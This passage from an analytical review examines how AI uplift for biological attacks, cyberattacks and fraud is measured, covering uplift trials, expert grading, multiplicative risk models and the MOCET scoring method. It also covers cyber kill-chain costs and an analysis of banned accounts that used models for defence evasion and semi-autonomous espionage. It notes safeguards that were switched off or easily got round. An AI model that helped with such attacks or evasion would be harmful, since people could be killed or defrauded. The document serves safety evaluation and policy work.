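The answers add up to 1,228, more than the number of questions, perhaps because some questions belong to more than one category. The table leaves out another published measure, the share of answers that were either dangerous or both accurate and complete. Ackerman and colleagues report this share as 47.6% overall but at least 75.9% in every category. These figures can't all be right if the categories cover all the answers. The overall figure fits the other results, so the category figures are probably wrong.

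The pilot had no human comparison group. Ackerman and colleagues chose questions that an ordinary search could not easily answer, and inferred uplift when the model answered them well. That is a reasonable filter, but it doesn't show that a novice could use the answers, and Hong and colleagues' trial is a reason not to assume that they could. The model's answers were also accurate much more often than they were complete, so a novice would still have had gaps to fill.

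Delivery and target selection had the highest shares of answers that raised a security concern, ahead of acquisition and production. The differences are small enough that chance could explain most of them, and Ackerman and colleagues saw no drastic variation between categories. None of the 29 answers on operational security met all three criteria, but with so few answers, the true rate could still be about 10%, the average for the whole benchmark.

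In all, about 123 answers were accurate, complete and concerning. Only 47 of them (38%) were about acquisition and production, the stages that other evaluations test most, while 28 (23%) were about target selection and delivery. Ackerman and colleagues advise the model's developer to strengthen safeguards across every category, since strengthening them only for laboratory questions would leave most of the concerning answers in place.

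## Why are planning and concealment hard to measure?

Participants in Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial could work towards a harmless virus, because growing cells and assembling DNA take similar skills whatever the end product is. The results were also easy to judge, since each task had a measurable pass mark and the assessors didn't know who had used AI.

Concealment has no harmless version that researchers could test. Hiding a biological attack is hard because other people would try to stop it if they knew about it, and they would have no reason to stop a harmless project. Success is also hard to observe, because it means that nobody notices anything, and a plan that has gone unnoticed could still fail months later.

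Researchers could test concealment by having participants hide a harmless project from investigators, but the test would be unrealistic. The investigators would know there was something to find, whereas police have to pick out a plotter among a great many innocent people. The participants would also have little to fear from being caught. And if someone did discover a reliable way to stay hidden, the exercise would have produced dangerous knowledge even though the project was harmless.

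Vaccaro and colleagues propose a general method for checking whether a safe task can stand in for a dangerous one. They would describe each task with numbers for features such as its complexity and the knowledge it requires, and use those numbers to calculate how similar any two tasks are. Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks to learn how similar two tasks must be before a result on one predicts a result on the other.

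Using safe tasks to estimate uplift on dangerous ones might work well for laboratory work, where researchers can compare many harmless procedures. It would be much harder for concealment, because somebody would still have to measure uplift on tasks close to the dangerous one. Only one of the 18 numbers in Vaccaro and colleagues' example, detectability, directly concerns being noticed. The example also sets two very different standards for safe tasks. In the main text, results on a safe task must explain more than 25% of the variation in results on similar tasks, but in the appendix a correlation of 0.25 is enough, which explains only about 6% (0.25² ≈ 0.06).

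### Relying on expert judgement

Researchers can't safely test planning and concealment, so they ask experts to judge written plans. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) call such ratings "projective" in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, their paper on the Amazon trial. An expert who gives a plan a 20% chance of escaping the police never finds out whether that estimate was right, so they can't learn from the outcome as a weather forecaster can. Many of the specialists who advised on *STREAM (ChemBio)* considered written plans a highly dubious guide to real attacks.

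Using several experts helps, but averaging their ratings can hide large disagreements. Gupta and colleagues brought in an extra expert when two ratings differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or when two probability estimates differed by at least 30 percentage points. They then averaged the ratings. Under this rule, one expert could give a plan a 5% chance and another a 30% chance without an extra expert being brought in. The average would be 17.5%, which neither expert believed, even though one estimate was six times the other.

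Agreement among expert graders wouldn't prove them right, since people with the same training can make the same mistake. Researchers could partly check their accuracy by asking them to rate disguised accounts of past criminal plots whose outcomes are known. The records would leave out plots that were never discovered, but the check would still identify graders who are consistently too confident.

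### Choices that can change the result

*RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had run or were running human uplift trials, in biology and other fields. Many of the problems it describes also affect laboratory trials, but some are worse in trials of planning or concealment. The table compares the design choices in three biology studies. One of them, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), tested people on questions and computer-based tasks.

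| Study | Participants | Comparison group | Time available | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 people with minimal laboratory experience | Internet, with AI models blocked | 156 hours over eight weeks | Safety classifiers off |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments | Internet, with AI search summaries off | Up to 13 hours for the longest tasks | On |
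| Gupta and colleagues, biology only | 139 people with some college-level biology but no degree in it | Internet search | Six hours, plus four for one group | Not stated |

All three studies define a novice by scientific background. Gupta and colleagues set limits on participants' education in biology but none on their operational knowledge. A literature student and a former soldier who had taken the same biology course would both count as novices, although the soldier might know far more about planning. A trial that measures help with operational stages should also record participants' operational experience.

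Real attackers won't volunteer for a trial, so researchers have to use stand-ins. This matters less for laboratory work, where a student and an attacker use the same equipment. Staying hidden also depends on the attacker's temperament, behavior under stress and the people around them. Gupta and colleagues gave participants a page about an imaginary attacker's life and motives to help them adopt that person's point of view, but reading it can't reproduce months of fear.

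Participants also differ in how well they use AI. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees expected a complete beginner to get little from a model at first but perhaps much more after six months of practice. Another distinguished between how well people use a model today and how well they might use it a few years after release. A trial measures the first, but a developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to estimate the second.

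Researchers have tried different ways to keep comparison groups from using AI. Zhang and colleagues told theirs to use a search setting that leaves out AI summaries. Hong and colleagues blocked AI models on the study's laptops and network. Even so, 4 of the 76 people in their comparison group reported occasionally using AI to study, though excluding them didn't change any conclusions. Paying people for good results makes them try harder, as a real attacker would, but it also gives the comparison group a reason to cheat.

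A study that blocks AI in the comparison group measures what a model adds to a world without AI, while one that allows older models measures what the new model adds to the tools people already have. Both comparisons are reasonable, but relying only on the second can hide a large change, which one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees called a "boiling frog" problem. Suppose that 10% of people succeed without AI and that each new model raises the figure by 5 percentage points. After four models, 30% succeed, but comparing each model with the previous one shows an increase of only 5 points. Developers should therefore compare new models with a fixed baseline as well as the current one.

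Time limits also make measurement difficult. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the organisation that ran Hong and colleagues' trial, lists the compressed timeframe among the likely reasons so few people succeeded, even with 156 hours. A short session leaves out most of the problem of concealment, because an attacker may have to keep a secret for months and adapt to unexpected events, while a participant with six hours can only describe what they would do.

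Another difficulty with longer trials is that the model may change before they finish. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees noticed that a model had started refusing more requests while the team was still preparing its experiment. If a developer updates a model halfway through a trial, some participants will have used a different version from the others. Developers could prevent this by giving researchers a fixed version. They would also have to wait for the results, and METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, observes that in-depth studies often don't fit commercial release cycles.

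### What a model knows, what it will say and what people achieve

Whether to leave a model's safeguards on depends on what the researchers want to measure. Turning them off brings a test closer to measuring the model's knowledge, because refusals affect the results less. In either case, the test doesn't measure what a person can achieve with the model's answers.

A single score can easily mix a model's knowledge with its tendency to refuse. Zhang and colleagues counted each refusal as zero in one of their tests of models working alone. Under that rule, a model that could answer 90% of the questions correctly but refused half of them at random would score 45%, the same as a model that answered every question and got 45% right. Someone who bypassed the models' safeguards could double the first model's score but would not raise the second's, because the second model had not refused any questions.

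A model's willingness to help is also separate from how well people perform with that help. Most of Zhang and colleagues' participants (89.6%) reported little difficulty getting potentially dangerous biological information despite the safeguards, but this does not show that they could use it.

Human performance depends on the task. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices were 4.16 times as accurate with AI models as without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four benchmarks that experts had also taken without AI, the novices with models outperformed the experts. Hong and colleagues tested models from about the same period and found no significant increase in the number of people who completed the core laboratory work.

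The two studies had different participants and tasks, so comparing them doesn't precisely measure the gap between written answers and practical performance. But the contrast is a strong reason not to equate good answers with practical ability. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* uses the term "real uplift" for help that improves laboratory performance, as distinct from knowledge. For concealment, researchers can measure only written answers. Nobody knows whether the same gap exists there, but if it does, whole-plan trials could overstate how much a model helps.

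Vaccaro and colleagues' uplift ratio needs a companion to show whether people are using a model well. They suggest a synergy ratio:

S = HAI / max(H, AI)

Here HAI is the performance of people with the model, H is the performance of people alone, and AI is the performance of the model alone. If people alone score 10%, the model alone scores 60% and people with the model score 40%, the uplift ratio is 40/10 = 4. The synergy ratio is 40/60, or about 0.67, so people are getting less from the model than it can provide. Zhang and colleagues found this pattern on many of their benchmarks. Uplift could therefore grow as people learn to use a model better, even if the model stays the same.

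For operational stages, the result from testing a model alone covers only part of the work. A model can write a plan for keeping a secret, but a person has to carry it out, for example by staying composed when a neighbour asks a question.

The uplift ratio is also unreliable when graders supply the scores, because a ratio makes sense only if zero on the scale means none of the thing being measured. Vaccaro and colleagues say the ratio allows comparisons between studies with different measures, including subjective quality scores, but with such scores it depends on where the scale starts. If a model raises a plan's score from 2 to 4 on a scale from 1 to 9, the ratio is 2. On a scale from 0 to 8, the same judgements would give scores of 1 and 3, and the ratio would be 3. Success rates don't have this problem, but nobody can observe a success rate for hiding an attack.

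This also makes it hard to decide how large a trial should be. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend making trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would raise a safety concern. For laboratory work, researchers could define that effect as a doubling of the number of people who succeed, but nobody yet knows how large an increase in concealment scores would lead to one more successful attack.

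### An early criticism and the later trials

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin et al., 2024) argued that the evidence did not support popular fears about AI and biological attacks. It reviewed four early studies of language models. The first, a classroom exercise with three groups of students, did not compare the models with the internet. The other three did, but all involved the same contractor, and one did not disclose its sample size. None clearly showed a statistically significant benefit over internet access.

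Peppin and colleagues also pointed out that information is only one part of an attack. They knew of no experiment that had tested how access to information through a model affects the later steps, and they called for analysis of the whole chain of steps. They added that dismissing the potential risk would be irresponsible.

Later trials have answered much of this criticism. Hong and colleagues announced their main outcome in advance, included an internet-only group and tested whether people could carry out laboratory work. Gupta and colleagues studied plans covering several stages, with many more participants than the early trials. Zhang and colleagues found a large and statistically significant benefit over the internet, at least on questions and computer-based tasks. They used general-purpose chatbots, so Peppin and colleagues' advice to focus on biology-specific models now looks too narrow.

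The call for evidence on the whole chain has been only partly answered. The later trials measure practical work at the production stage and written plans for several other stages. None tests whether a person who receives advice then succeeds at concealment or deployment, and for good reason none ever will.

The early trials were also too small for their lack of significant results to be reassuring. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend supporting claims of safety with equivalence testing, in which researchers decide in advance how much uplift would be acceptable and then test whether the evidence rules out more.

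### Reporting results without helping attackers

Outsiders can check a laboratory result without learning how to make a weapon, because researchers can publish the pass mark for a harmless task. But a marking scheme for concealment is an information hazard. Graders can't explain why one plan would probably escape notice and another wouldn't without giving advice on escaping notice. Even publishing only the result for a narrow step could show an attacker where a model is most useful.

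Secrecy already makes the evidence hard to assess. Of the 16 trials that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, three were unlikely to be published, for commercial or security reasons. One interviewee complained that developers' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a plan. Publishing these basic facts would barely help an attacker.

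Researchers have tried or proposed several compromises for more sensitive details. Gupta and colleagues published average ratings. The designers of the Bacterial Biothreat Schema gave only vetted users access to its list of tasks. *STREAM (ChemBio)* allows developers to withhold sensitive information if they share it with an independent body that vouches for it. Vaccaro and colleagues want government AI safety institutes to hold trial plans and results in secure registries, and to review each plan before the trial begins.

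| Compromise | What it lets people check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing only aggregate scores | Whether the model helped overall or at a broad stage | Readers can't judge the questions or the grading |
| Vetted access | Approved researchers can examine the details | Everyone else has to trust them and whoever approves them |
| Independent attestation | An outside body can confirm what the developer withheld | Its value depends on the body's expertise and independence |
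| Government registries | Officials can see whether a developer changed its criteria after the results came in | The public may learn little, and governments may disagree about what to release |

These approaches work best together. A developer could publish the basic design and a score for each broad stage, then give an independent body the plans, the marking scheme and the individual ratings. For operational stages, that body would need people who have investigated crimes as well as biologists.

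## How does uplift at one stage change the overall risk?

Suppose a trial shows that a new AI model enables an additional one in ten science graduates to make a virus in a laboratory. The developer still doesn't know how much more likely an epidemic has become, because most people who could make a virus would never try, and many who tried would fail for other reasons. Righetti's report for GovAI contains a risk model for estimating that change in likelihood from the trial result. It covers only epidemic attacks by individuals and very small groups, so other attackers and other kinds of agent would need separate models.

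### Six numbers multiplied together

The model has six parameters:

- Number of actors (A) is how many people have a given level of education and enough money for the equipment.
- Laboratory success (L) is the share of them who could make a known virus in a working laboratory if nobody interfered.
- Operational success (O) is the share of those people who would also get past the obstacles outside the laboratory.
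- Radicalisation (R) is the share who would actually spend at least a month of a given year trying to make a virus as a weapon.
- Escalation (E) is the chance that a release kills at least 10,000 people, which is how the report defines an epidemic.
- Deaths (D) is the number of people an epidemic would kill.

Multiplying all six gives the expected number of deaths per year:

expected deaths = A × L × O × R × E × D.

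Multiplying the first three parameters gives the number of people capable of an attack, and multiplying the first five gives roughly the annual chance of an epidemic. Righetti estimates the parameters separately for three groups. Where a cell has two values, the second is for a scenario where AI coaches people through both the laboratory work and the operational planning.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
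|---|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Laboratory success | 20%, then 40% | 1%, then 11% | 0.05%, then 1% |
| Operational success | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03, then 0.06 | 0.01, then 0.02 |
| Chance of an epidemic after release | 20% | 20% | 20% |

(Some of the report's tables give different values for operational success, and round the 0.05% up to 0.1%.)

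For science graduates without AI coaching, 20 million × 1% × 26% gives 52,000 capable people. Multiplying by 0.03 per million and then by 20% gives an annual epidemic risk of about 0.03%. Across all three groups, the same arithmetic gives about 98,000 capable people and a risk of 0.15%. The published figures, 89,000 and 0.15%, differ slightly because they come from a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value for each parameter from its plausible range and multiplies them.

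Biologists make up a fifth of the capable people in this calculation but account for about three-quarters of the risk, because the model assumes they are ten times as likely as science graduates to try.

### What happens when laboratory success rises

Righetti's hypothetical AI scenario assumes two test results and no further safeguards. In a three-month randomised trial, the share of science graduates who can make a virus is 10 percentage points higher with AI. In a separate study, graduates with AI write attack plans that expert judges score at 7 out of 9 on average. The internet-only teams in RAND's early trial averaged about 3.5.

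| | Without AI coaching | With AI coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Capable people | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.87 million) |
| Annual epidemic risk | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 12.75%) |
| Annual epidemic risk, reviewers' median | 0.1% (0.01% to 1%) | 0.6% (0.1% to 3.3%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |
| Expected deaths per year, reviewers' median | 2,000 (100 to 68,000) | 8,000 (550 to 250,000) |

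(Brackets show 90% ranges.)

The number of capable people rises elevenfold, but the risk rises only sevenfold because nearly all the newly capable people belong to groups assumed in the model to be less likely to attempt an attack.

It would be easy to read this as the effect of laboratory success among science graduates rising from 1% to 11%. In fact the scenario changes five values. Adding the changes one at a time, using the central estimates, shows how much each contributes:

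| Change | Annual epidemic risk |
|---|---|
| No AI coaching | 0.15% |
| Science graduates' laboratory success rises from 1% to 11% | 0.47% |
| Biologists' laboratory success also doubles | 0.58% |
| Everyone else's laboratory success also rises to 1% | 0.68% |
| Attempt rates also double in the two less expert groups | 1.13% |

The trial would measure only the first of these changes, which triples the risk. The rest of the increase comes from assumptions about people who weren't in the trial and about how many more people would attempt an attack. These assumptions are plausible, but a trial of graduates provides little evidence for them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, recommends reporting uplift separately for different groups of users instead of extrapolating from one.

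Even the scenario's first change, a gain of 10 points, may be too large. Righetti estimates that of the people who would spend a month on such a project, only about 32% would spend three months and 8% a year. A trial pays its participants to keep going for the full three months. If 32% of real attackers lasted that long, a 10-point gain among trial participants would amount to only about 3 points among everyone who started, unless people who continued for longer gained much more.

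The increase in risk is clearer than the large overlap between the two scenarios' ranges suggests, because much of the uncertainty is common to both. For example, if the true chance of an epidemic after release were 40% instead of 20%, both risks would double and the second would still be seven times the first. The model therefore estimates how much AI coaching would multiply the risk more reliably than it estimates the size of the risk.

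Under the model's assumptions, expected annual deaths are probably well above the published figure of 14,000. Multiplying the annual risk of 1.05% by the model's central estimate of 2.5 million deaths gives about 26,000. The published figure appears to be the median of the simulations, but an expected value is a mean, and a few simulations with enormous death tolls raise the mean above the median.

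### Why the stages aren't independent

Multiplying success rates for the general population would be correct only if the stages were independent. Since people who succeed in the laboratory are probably likelier to succeed elsewhere too, the correct calculation is

P(both) = P(laboratory success) × P(operational success, given laboratory success).

If 1% of the 20 million science graduates could succeed in the laboratory, Righetti's general estimate of 20% for operational success implies that 40,000 could do both. The 50% estimate for people who have already succeeded in the laboratory implies 100,000.

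Long chains make the problem worse. In one of the report's rough checks, a laboratory procedure has 14 hard steps, each with a 3% chance of error, so the chance of completing them all is 0.97¹⁴, or about 65%. The true figure should be higher, because someone who has completed 13 steps without a mistake is probably skilled and so less likely to fail the last one. Forecasters call this kind of error the multiple-stage fallacy. The more stages they divide an event into, the lower their final estimate tends to be, because they forget to raise the probability of each stage to account for success at earlier ones.

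*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* defines each stage's probability as conditional on success at all earlier stages, and estimates it separately for each type of attacker. Multiplying the stage probabilities is then an exact way to calculate an attacker's overall chance of success. But someone has to supply those conditional probabilities, and testing ordinary volunteers on a single stage doesn't measure them.

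The same paper also allows for alternative routes through a stage. If an attacker can try several, the chance that at least one works is

p = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…

If an attacker tries two routes, each with a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 19%, so a model that includes only one route understates the risk. However, the 19% figure assumes that the routes fail independently. If the same lack of skill would ruin both, the true figure could be barely above 10%.

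Concealment is especially hard to model by multiplying stage probabilities because it isn't confined to one stage. The paper's full model adds evasion as a sixth stage after OpenAI's five, but some of the risk of being caught belongs in each of the other stages. An analyst who counts that risk twice will underestimate the chance of success, and one who omits it will overestimate that chance.

### The operational parameter that doesn't move

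The AI scenario includes a coach for operations but leaves operational success unchanged. Righetti explains in a footnote that AI would help people with planning but would also let less capable people reach that stage, and that these two effects should roughly cancel.

Both effects are real, and ignoring the second would be a mistake. But there is no particular reason for them to be the same size, and the report gives no calculation to show that they are. How much operational help the assumption implies depends on the starting value, which varies within the report:

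| Where it appears | Biologists | Science graduates and everyone else | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summary table | 67% | 33% | Caught or stopped |
| Tables of results | 67% | 26% | Caught or stopped |
| Table in the section on the parameter | 65% | 26% | Success rate |
| Text of the same section | Somewhat higher than novices | 50% | Success rate |

The label "caught or stopped" must be a mistake. If 67% of biologists failed and only 26% of novices did, novices would be the better operators, which contradicts the report's reasoning. The total would also be about 232,000 capable people, far more than the published 89,000. Reading the percentages as success rates gives a total close to the published one.

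Whether the figure for novices should be 26%, 33% or 50% is less clear. The published total fits 26% best, but the report also gives a separate count of 100,000 capable science graduates, which is the number 50% would produce.

The choice matters a great deal for operational uplift. Suppose that the newly capable novices would succeed operationally at the general rate of 20% without AI planning help. We can then compare the scenario as published with one in which AI helps only in the laboratory:

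| | If the parameter is 26% | If the parameter is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Annual risk with laboratory and operational coaching | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Annual risk with laboratory coaching alone | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Share of the risk due to operational coaching | About a sixth | About half |

These calculations are rough. They keep the doubled attempt rates in both cases, and the newly capable people might do somewhat better than 20%, which would reduce the share due to operational coaching. But the calculations show that holding the parameter fixed leaves an unstated amount of operational uplift in the model, and that amount could be small or very large.

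The cancellation argument is also weaker for biologists. Because their laboratory success only doubles, the average ability of those who succeed should fall less, yet their operational success also stays fixed.

It would be better to publish two scenarios, one with laboratory coaching alone and one with both kinds of coaching, and to estimate operational success separately in each. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a suitable procedure, in which experts estimate each parameter's value at several levels of AI capability. Analysts can skip a parameter that AI could hardly change, for instance because its baseline is already very high. That exception doesn't cover operational success, since even the biologists fail about a third of the time.

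An evaluator would also need to convert a plan's score into a probability of success. Righetti's model has no way to do this, so a plan that scored 9 would change the result no more than one that scored 7. Judges in the proposed study would score the choice of agent, the acquisition of DNA and the release. The definition leaves out avoiding the police, which is one of the obstacles the parameter covers.

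### What the reviewers thought

Eleven people reviewed the estimates in March and April 2025. Six were experts in subjects such as biosecurity and terrorism, and five were superforecasters, people with a strong record of accurate predictions. They read a draft, spent about five hours on their own estimates and could revise them after seeing a summary of everyone's answers. They could also depart from the model in their final estimates.

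The experts' median for the AI scenario was 0.6% a year, a little over half of the report's 1.05%. Their median for the number of capable people was 350,000, compared with the report's 981,000, so much of the disagreement was about how many people AI would enable. These differences are small compared with those among individual experts, some of whose 90% ranges didn't overlap.

The reviewers generally agreed with the report, but this is weaker support than it seems, because they had seen Righetti's numbers and reasoning before giving their own. A separate survey of 46 experts and 22 superforecasters, who hadn't seen them, produced higher estimates on the closest comparable question. Their estimate of the annual risk rose from 0.3% to about 2%, but that question included laboratory accidents. The survey isn't fully independent of the report either, because Righetti used some of its other answers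 to estimate the parameters.

Several reviewers disliked the operational parameter. One couldn't separate it from laboratory success because the two were "too intertwined". Another warned that the person who handles the science "may be terrible at operational security issues". A third raised the estimate slightly for the AI scenario but doubted that the parameter was useful, and according to the report, four others made the same point. The second reviewer's objection deserves more attention because laboratory skill and discretion may be only weakly related. If so, the adjustment from 20% to 50% is too large.

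### Scoring a model's instructions step by step

*Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring* (Kim and Potluri, 2025) starts from a model's answers instead of a population of attackers. It divides an attack into research, procurement, building and deployment, but calculates probabilities only for the building stage. It breaks a model's instructions into steps, estimates the chance that each step is right and multiplies those chances together. It then multiplies the result by the average number of casualties in past attacks with the same weapon.

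To estimate the chance of success at each step, a program finds the 20 most similar items in a set of benchmark questions and uses the model's record on them. The method is inexpensive and automatic, but a model that answers similar exam questions correctly may not be able to give instructions that a novice could carry out.

Kim and Potluri tested a small open-weight model (one that anyone can download and modify) with reduced safeguards. For one weapon, they multiplied a calculated 1.18% chance of success by an average of 49.6 casualties to get a score of about 0.58 casualties per attempt. They multiplied this by 30, the number of mass murders in their source for 2017, to get 17.5 casualties a year. This would be a forecast only if attackers made 30 attempts a year with this weapon and this model's instructions, so it is better read as the score expressed on a familiar scale.

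Two experts with doctoral-level training estimated that the same instructions had a 16.5% chance of success, 14 times the calculated figure. For another weapon, they estimated 0.5%, below the calculated 0.82%. The paper presents this comparison as indirect support for the method, but it is hard to count a fourteenfold disagreement as support.

The method also treats the steps as independent. Kim and Potluri report that a 10% deviation in the step probabilities changes the final score by only about 1%, but their proof applies only when unequal probabilities are replaced by their correct average. Errors in the same direction at every step would compound. If ten steps each had an 80% chance of success and the program estimated 88%, the calculated chance of completing all ten would be 28% instead of 11%.

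They acknowledge that the score is an order-of-magnitude estimate and assumes a user who can't check facts or ask follow-up questions. It could still help compare two versions of a model, since more accurate instructions should score higher. But it has no baseline, so it doesn't measure uplift, and better help with deployment or concealment wouldn't change it. Righetti's model at least includes that help, though only as a fixed value.

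### Should anyone calculate the risk of terrorism?

Some risk analysts reject this kind of multiplication altogether. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, criticise a formula that the US Department of Homeland Security was using:

risk = probability of attack × probability of success × consequences.

The GovAI model is a more detailed version of the same product. Brown and Cox accept such methods for earthquakes and reactor failures, but attackers can change their plans in response to a risk assessment. They may avoid the attack that defenders rank as most likely, which makes the ranking wrong, or choose the one that defenders rank as most likely to succeed, which makes the ranking self-fulfilling.

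Attackers may also know things that defenders don't. Brown and Cox illustrate this with invented records of two kinds of attack:

| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Less skilled attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

B works about twice as often as A for both kinds of attacker, and looks weak in the bottom row only because skilled attackers have rarely tried it. A defender who sees only that row will protect against A. If better defences then push everyone from A to B, the success rate for each group will roughly double. The operational parameter has a similar weakness, because its value depends on which attackers reach that stage, and AI changes which ones do.

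Another of their examples is relevant to chatbots. An attacker can choose plan A, with a 30% chance of working, or plan B, with a 60% chance. A defender would concentrate on B. But if the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, there is a 40% chance that they will switch to A, and splitting the defences becomes the better choice. If the attacker can check both plans, there is a 28% chance (0.7 × 0.4) that they will find neither works, in which case they may give up. An AI model that gave accurate advice could therefore change which attacks people attempt as well as how often they succeed, and a fixed chain of probabilities does not account for the change in attackers' choices.

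Defenders of the formula, led by the risk analyst Barry Ezell, replied that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't show that the alternatives would work at full scale. They also cited the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, Brown and Cox (2011) answered that analysts can't consider information they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They added that the formula omits correlations between its terms, and that these correlations can reverse its rankings.

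Their argument is strongest against using such numbers to decide which targets to protect, because attackers can choose other targets. A developer deciding whether to add safeguards to a model doesn't have to predict which city attackers will choose, although attackers can still adapt, for instance by switching to another company's model.

Righetti's case for calculating is also more modest than the one Brown and Cox attacked. Righetti accepts that the evidence is poor, and that a forecaster's record on common events reveals little about their accuracy on very rare ones. The main argument is that developers have to make these decisions anyway, and that explicit numbers let critics see which assumption they reject. In this model, for example, the problem with the operational parameter is visible only because the report printed its values. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* is more cautious.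 It sets out the same kind of product for biological attacks, finds the evidence too thin to support a numerical threshold, and uses the structure to identify what evidence is missing.

Brown and Cox recommend choosing measures that hold up across the whole range of plausible probabilities instead of relying on a single estimate. The published ranges allow a simple version of this test. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes the death or grave injury of thousands of people. The scenario's expected deaths reach that level on the author's central estimate of 14,000 a year and on the reviewers' 8,000, but not at the bottom of the reviewers' range, 550. The case for safeguards against this scenario therefore holds on both the author's estimate and the typical reviewer's. At the bottom of the range, it would depend on what the safeguards cost.

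## What can evaluations of cyberattack and fraud teach?

Risk estimates for biological attacks depend on judgement because so few attacks have happened. Cyberattacks and frauds happen every day, and researchers can rehearse many cyberattacks on simulated networks. Evaluations of these crimes therefore show how well researchers can measure each stage of an attack when they have much more evidence.

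### What each phase of a cyberattack costs

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025), Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind judge a model by how much it could reduce the resources an attack requires. They think AI is most dangerous where it makes it easy to complete a phase that used to take months of work or rare expertise.

The researchers started with more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in real cyberattacks, chose seven common types of attack and divided them into the phases of the cyber kill chain. Ten of Google's offensive-security experts then looked at 13 major attacks since 2010 and estimated how many days of work and how much money a typical Google specialist would need to repeat each phase without AI. The researchers priced the labour at a salary of $500,000 and called a phase a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of an attack's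 total cost.

| Phase | Attacks where it was a bottleneck | Average share of cost |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | 7 | 19.2% |
| Weaponization | 9 | 35.9% |
| Delivery | 4 | 8.3% |
| Exploitation | 4 | 9.8% |
| Installation | 2 | 3.2% |
| Command and control | 3 | 6.4% |
| Actions on objectives | 5 | 17.6% |

(The averages appear to cover all 13 attacks, since they add up to about 100%.)

Rodriguez and colleagues list reconnaissance, evasion and persistence (keeping access once inside) as the phases that evaluators had neglected, which looks a lot like the gap in biology. Reconnaissance, which is largely research on the target, cost about twice as much as exploitation, the phase that evaluators had studied most. But weaponization, a mostly technical phase, cost the most, so the costs also support testing technical work first.

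The sample of 13 attacks is so small that one of them, the 2020 SolarWinds espionage campaign, raises the average for the final phase from 11.0% to 17.6%. The team also chose the attacks for their impact, so the estimates describe what a successful attack requires, not where most attackers give up.

The team then gave an early-2025 Google model 50 private challenges aimed at the bottlenecks, and it solved 11. It solved 40% of the challenges in operational security, such as avoiding detection, but only about 6% of those in exploiting vulnerabilities. These percentages are consistent with 6 of 15 challenges and 1 of 16, so they are rough, and the model is long out of date. Still, a test of exploitation alone would have missed that this model did best at operational security.

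### What Anthropic's banned users were doing

AI companies can also study how attackers use their models. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It matched 13,873 observed actions to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 broad tactics.

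They also scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 by adding ratings of the user's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second.

Most risk formulas multiply their terms, so a zero anywhere makes the total zero. An account that had produced working malware but had no known victim would score zero, even though defenders would want to know about it. Adding the ratings avoids this problem, but the sum only ranks how worrying an account is. It doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise from 33% to 56% doesn't mean that attacks became more successful.

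The figures also count only users whom one company detected, banned and could describe in enough detail, so they leave out attackers who escaped notice or used another company's models. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase. They also write that the number of attackers using AI is growing. That may well be true, but we can't infer it from percentages in a selected sample.

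The analysis is more useful for seeing which stages these users wanted help with. About 84% used the models for defence evasion, the largest category. Only 54 accounts (6.5%) used them for moving through a network after breaking in. Those 54 had an average risk score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 overall, though part of this difference may exist because the scoring gives extra weight to such activities.

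The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score. The correlation was 0.27, which means it explained about 7% of the variation (0.27² ≈ 0.07). The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025 got the maximum score of 100, yet it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users. It stood out because it had built software that let the model carry out one stage after another on its own, which a checklist of completed stages would not show.

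### Testing a fraud from planning to scaling

Records of misuse show what people asked for, which may not be where a model could help most. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) designed a test that covers every stage. *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026) studies romance scams, identity theft and CEO impersonation, which is a form of business email compromise, the crime Talos wrote out as a crime script.

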